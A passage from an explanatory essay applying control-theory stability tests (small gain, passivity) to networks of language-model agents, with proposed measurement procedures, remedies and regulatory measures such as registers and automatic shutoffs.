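The other test uses passivity. A passive system cannot give out more energy than it has taken in and stored, where "energy" means input multiplied by output, added up over time. If the system is linear with one input and one output, its response to any sine wave must be at most a quarter of a cycle ahead or behind. *Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids* (2026), which applies the idea to inverters, gives the standard theorem that two passive systems that oppose each other's changes form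 a stable loop if at least one is strictly passive and the product of their gains is below 1 at extremely high frequencies. The theorem sets no limit on the gains at ordinary frequencies.

Suppose a selling agent raises its price by $2 for each extra unit a buying agent wants, and the buyer cuts its demand by 3 units for each extra dollar. Both adjust gradually, closing about 63% of the remaining gap each hour. The product of the gains is 6, and the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only when the product is below 1. But the loop still settles, because both agents are passive and the buyer's cut in demand counteracts the price rise. An outside change that would have added 7 units of demand at a fixed price ends up adding 1.

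The table also shows what happens if the buyer is a speculator who buys more as the price rises, and if both agents respond less strongly.

| Seller's response | Buyer's response | Product | If the buyer cuts demand | If the buyer speculates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 per unit | 3 units per dollar | 6 | Settles if the total delay is under about 23 minutes | Grows about fourfold every hour |
| $0.50 per unit | 1.2 units per dollar | 0.6 | Settles with any delay | Settles with any delay |

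The small-gain test strictly limits how strongly the agents can respond, but it guarantees stability whatever the delay and whichever way they push. The passivity test allows much stronger responses, but an extra delay can break its guarantee, because the response to fast oscillations then lags by more than a quarter of a cycle. A loop that fails either test may still be stable.

The two-agent version of small gain would also not detect the problem with cruise control. A one-way line of cars contains no loop, so it passes the test however much each car amplifies disturbances. Zhou and colleagues' condition for learned controllers detects the problem because it rules out growth along a chain as well as around a loop.

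Passivity is harder to extend to a mixed population. In the networks that *Passivity Compensation* (2025) studies, the combined system of agents and connections can be passive only if no more than one agent is non-passive. An agent that takes time to think before it answers is generally not passive, so a group of language models would usually not meet this condition.

### Agents that are random, adaptive or able to look ahead

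Both tests require a limit on how strongly an agent can respond. *Large Language Models in the Loop* points out that language models have no such built-in limit, and instead assumes that large errors are rare. But even if only one decision in 10,000 exceeds the limit, a group of 100 agents that each make 100 decisions a day will exceed it about once a day.

An average gain below 1 is not enough either. Suppose each agent in a chain has a gain of 0.4 or 1.4, with equal probability. The average gain is 0.9, so after 20 agents the average disturbance has shrunk to 12% of its original size. But its root-mean-square size, which gives more weight to large disturbances, has grown by 80%. The disturbance almost disappears in most runs and becomes very large in a few, so a developer who tried the chain ten times would probably think it was safe.

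Language models can also respond abruptly. A small change in a price forecast might turn "buy" into "sell", which would make the gain very large.

Agents that learn pose a different problem, because a gain measured today may be wrong next month. *Networked AI* (2026) proves that a group of adapting agents settles if each one learns in small enough steps and the agents do not disturb one another's learning too much. It calls these conditions plausible in controlled deployments but not automatic in arbitrary networks. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) shows that passivity can also cover some learning rules, but this requires equations for how the agent learns. A company that rents a language model does not have those equations, and an update from the provider can change thousands of agents overnight.

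Gain can be undefined when agents act on what they expect others to do. An investor who expects others to leave a fund may leave before anyone else does, so there is no disturbance to divide the investor's response by. Testing one agent while holding the others fixed would miss this, because the agent's choice depends on what it thinks they will do. Foresight can also stabilize a group, as it may have done for Beer Game players who could see their customers' stock.

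### How to measure gain in language-model agents

These difficulties make measurement more useful than a proof for now. Existing experiments already contain most of the pieces of a workable procedure:

1. Run the group twice under the same conditions, with one input changed in the second run. Also run pairs in which nothing changes, to see how far answers differ by chance.
2. Repeat this many times, with different random seeds (the starting numbers that fix chance events such as customer demand). Report the largest responses as well as the average.
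3. Vary the size, direction and speed of the disturbance, since the gain can depend on all three.
4. Lengthen the chain. With a gain of 1.1, going from 8 agents to 16 raises the total growth from 2.1 times to 4.6 times. If each agent only adds its own independent errors, the spread between runs grows by a factor of about 1.4.
5. In a loop, cut one connection, put a disturbance in on one side of the cut and measure what arrives at the other. Then reconnect the loop and check the prediction over more rounds.
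6. Give the same disturbance to all the agents at once, to detect synchronisation.
7. Count failed calls to the model separately from decisions, and record what the software did instead.

Showing that an agent's gain is above 1 can take many runs. Suppose customers want 4 more cases and an agent orders 5 more, a gain of 1.25, while its orders typically vary by 4 cases between identical runs. It takes about 128 runs with the extra demand and 128 without it before the estimated gain is two standard errors above 1.

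Amar ran three games per condition, which was too few. The whole pilot cost less than $1 in model fees, so studies of small models have little reason to run so few games.

Amar's failed calls also had different causes. Eight calls to GPT-6 Luna failed in the first round because the account allowed only 20 requests a minute. If many of a company's agents shared one account, such a limit could make them fail together, and an analyst might mistake this for coordinated behaviour.

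Yu, Lu and colleagues come closest to carrying out the whole procedure in *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026). They ran six arrangements of agents on questions that require facts from several documents, with and without a planted error. By comparing the paired runs, they estimated how errors enter each agent's input and how the agent's output responds. They then combined these estimates along the path messages take to predict the effect on the final answer.

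The predictions ranked conditions well. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.83 to 0.85 for three models, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the best method that ignored intermediate steps. But they were only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. Whether a disturbance grows or shrinks depends on the size of the effect, so a good ranking is not enough to certify a group as stable.

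Yu and colleagues also found that the range of estimates for single agents was about a fifth as wide with about 100 measurements as with five. They measured the agents within a particular arrangement, so a company that rearranged its agents would have to measure again. Another language model scored the errors, and its scores agreed more closely with those of two stronger models for factual errors than for hallucinations.

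A chain of models can reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of up to three models. Their score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third, an average factor of about 0.80 per step. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents may have removed some true claims along with the false ones.

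This factor compares the first answer with the last rather than a disturbed run with an undisturbed one, so it is not quite a gain. Every agent also saw the original question and all the earlier answers, while a factory in the Beer Game sees only its customer's orders. Results from one kind of chain may therefore not carry over to the other.

### Matching remedies to routes

| Remedy | Where it fits | Cost |
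|---|---|---|
| Slower or smaller responses | Chains, and loops with late corrections | Longer gaps or more stock, and slow adjustment to lasting changes |
| A shared reference, such as road speed or shoppers' purchases | Chains and loops where agents see only their neighbours | Someone must supply it, and an error in it reaches everyone |
| Caps on spending, prices or orders | Loops that reinforce themselves, and panic buying | They also block large responses that are justified |
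| Halts | Fast loops where a pause lets other people step in | They cut links between markets, and restarting can cause a new surge |
| Spread-out thresholds | Synchronisation | Some agents act earlier or later than suits their owners |
| Training on group outcomes | Chains and loops of agents that can learn | Access to the models, realistic practice and agreement on whose costs count |

Slowing an agent down can mean making it react less strongly or less often. A car that brakes less sharply has a lower gain. A bookseller that updates its price once a week instead of once a day has the same gain per round, so the price still spirals, but more slowly. The extra time is valuable if a person is watching. Chiodo and Müller calculate that if the booksellers had updated ten times a second, a $20 book would have passed $2 million in five seconds.

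Yu and colleagues found that a false fact introduced at one agent lowered the accuracy of the final answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while the same error in the input that all agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points. A shared source of information therefore needs more checking than any single agent does.

Caps limit the damage from agents' decisions but don't improve the decisions themselves. In Long and colleagues' shorter games, Llama 4 Maverick's costs still varied between runs by 37% of the mean with a budget limit, compared with 46% without one.

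Designers can also keep the language model out of the fast loop. *Large Language Models in the Loop* recommends letting it choose goals and settings every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with a stability proof makes the rapid adjustments and a safety filter checks the model's choices. If a call to the model fails, the last setting stays in force. The survey presents this as a design template, not a theorem. The model can then choose only settings that engineers have already shown to be safe, which suits a power grid but would defeat the purpose of a committee that debates policy.

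For committees, the connections between agents are an easier target. Besides shortening the agents' memory of earlier arguments, Shimao and colleagues tried removing one role at a time. Removing the chair, whose job was to draw the discussion together, reduced the divergence between runs in all five scenarios, though the effect was clear in only two. A committee without a chair may also be worse at reaching a conclusion.

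Repairing a single agent can also help. Yu and colleagues disabled parts of the agents' instructions and used their model to decide which agent to restore. Restoring one raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, close to the intact group's 0.32. This works when one agent has a fault, but there may be no faulty agent to find if every agent works as designed.

### When a remedy helps in one place and harms in another

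Jiang and colleagues found that letting agents see one another's stock steadied their supply chains, but Karten and colleagues found that letting customers compare more firms made price wars worse.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Stock data helps a supplier tell whether an order reflects real demand or a customer's panic. Price comparisons make customers react more strongly to small price differences, which raises the market's gain. Karten and colleagues suggest that firms also undercut more aggressively when they see more of their competitors' prices, but the experiment does not isolate this effect. The typhoon warning did harm differently, by giving every firm a reason to order on the same day.

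This doesn't explain why stock data often made the bullwhip effect worse for Long and colleagues' agents. Some models may misuse information that others handle well, but nobody has run both sets of models in the same game. Joo and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents that negotiated with one another reduced the bullwhip effect. Negotiation would be a riskier remedy among competing sellers, who could use it to keep prices high.

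Diversity also has mixed results. Adding AI providers did not reduce extreme selling among Kohli's simulated investors, but varying their risk limits did. Diversity therefore seems most useful when agents differ in whatever triggers the shared action.

In Shimao and colleagues' committees, mixing models increased the divergence between runs only when agents had no assigned roles. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the uniform committees used only GPT-4.1-mini, while the mixed ones added four other models, any of which might be less stable by itself.

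Adding a dissenter is another way to make a group more diverse. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested how often a model goes along with a wrong answer from seven peers, then replaced some of the peers with allies who disagreed with that answer. For the large models, conformity fell from 7.1% with no allies to 6.0% with one and 1.3% with three. For the smallest models, it was 27.8% with no allies, 29.2% with one and 25.2% with two, and dropped to 3.5% only when four of the seven were allies. One dissenting agent might therefore do little for a group of small models, which need the most help.

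### Registers, licences and automatic shutoffs

Chiodo and Müller propose three measures for programs that may interact without their owners' knowledge: a register of important systems, licences for the people or companies that build and deploy them, and compulsory automatic shutoffs. They would begin with the riskiest systems.

Chiodo and Müller argue for a partial register by counting pairs. N systems form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so if half of a large population is registered, only a quarter of the pairs consist of two unregistered systems. They treat the other 75% as dealt with. But most of those pairs include one unregistered system, and predicting an interaction usually requires knowing both systems. If both must be registered, registering half the systems covers a quarter of the pairs, and registering a tenth covers 1%.

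To assess the risk of synchronisation, a regulator would want to know how many agents use the same model, version and trigger, and how much money or power those agents control. Companies would object to revealing this, as Chiodo and Müller expect. Other traders could also use a public list of the prices at which agents sell to work out how far to push the market to trigger those sales.

A register could still help to establish who is behind each agent. In a second market that Karten and colleagues simulated, one dishonest seller of used cars ran up to nine of the 12 seller accounts. When an account's reputation fell too low, the seller retired it and opened a new one with a good starting score. When there were nine such accounts, they took 10–17% of revenue, and buyers made about six bids per round, compared with ten when there were three. Counting accounts would have greatly overestimated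 the number of independent sellers.

Licences would do less about collective instability. Training might teach developers to look for feedback loops, and the threat of losing a licence might make them careful. But a competent developer can build an agent that passes every test alone and still amplifies disturbances when it interacts with other agents.

Shutoffs have a better record, and in a loop between two parties, only one needs a shutoff. Chiodo and Müller cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 after a technician failed to copy new code to one of its servers. They suggest that a limit of $1 million in trades a minute could have saved the firm, which was trading about $29 million a minute. But a large trading firm may well exceed $1 million a minute on a normal day, so the limit would have to depend on its usual volume. The example also involves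 faulty software at one firm, not well-behaved agents.

A compulsory shutoff could itself cause collective failure. The inverters' 50.2 hertz rule and the settings that made data centres leave the grid together were both automatic shutoffs. If a law gave every trading agent the same trigger, they might all withdraw when the market most needed buyers. Regulators would have to spread the triggers out and specify what an agent does after its trigger trips, such as reducing its orders gradually.

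### Testing a population that nobody owns

A carmaker can test for collective instability by lining up seven of its own cars and braking, but nobody can test all the agents that trade shares or set prices together, because they belong to different companies and keep changing. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that stability may depend on quantities that different agents control, such as how fast each one adapts, which makes it hard for any one agent to certify its own part.

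Model providers, trading platforms and regulators could each test part of the system. A model provider can run thousands of copies of its own model together, but it does not know what instructions customers will add or which competitors' models its own will interact with. An exchange or online marketplace sees every order or price on its platform and can set rules there, but a disturbance may begin elsewhere. A regulator can demand data from providers and platforms. It can also build simulations, as the Bank of England is doing with language-model investors, but it has to guess how real agents will behave in a crisis.

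For chains and some loops, a common standard could replace a test of the whole population. If the standard sets a maximum gain below 1 and a maximum delay, each designer can test their own product against it. Zhou and colleagues' agent-by-agent proof works in much the same way. The standard would reject some agents that are harmless in practice, and designers would have to retest after each significant model update.

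No limit on a single agent's gain can prevent synchronisation, so someone has to add up what the agents do. Grid operators already measure total supply and demand through the frequency, and an exchange can total the orders it receives. For AI investors who trade in many places, the most concrete suggestion so far is Kohli's proposal to combine companies' figures without revealing any client's trades. It would work only if the large companies took part.
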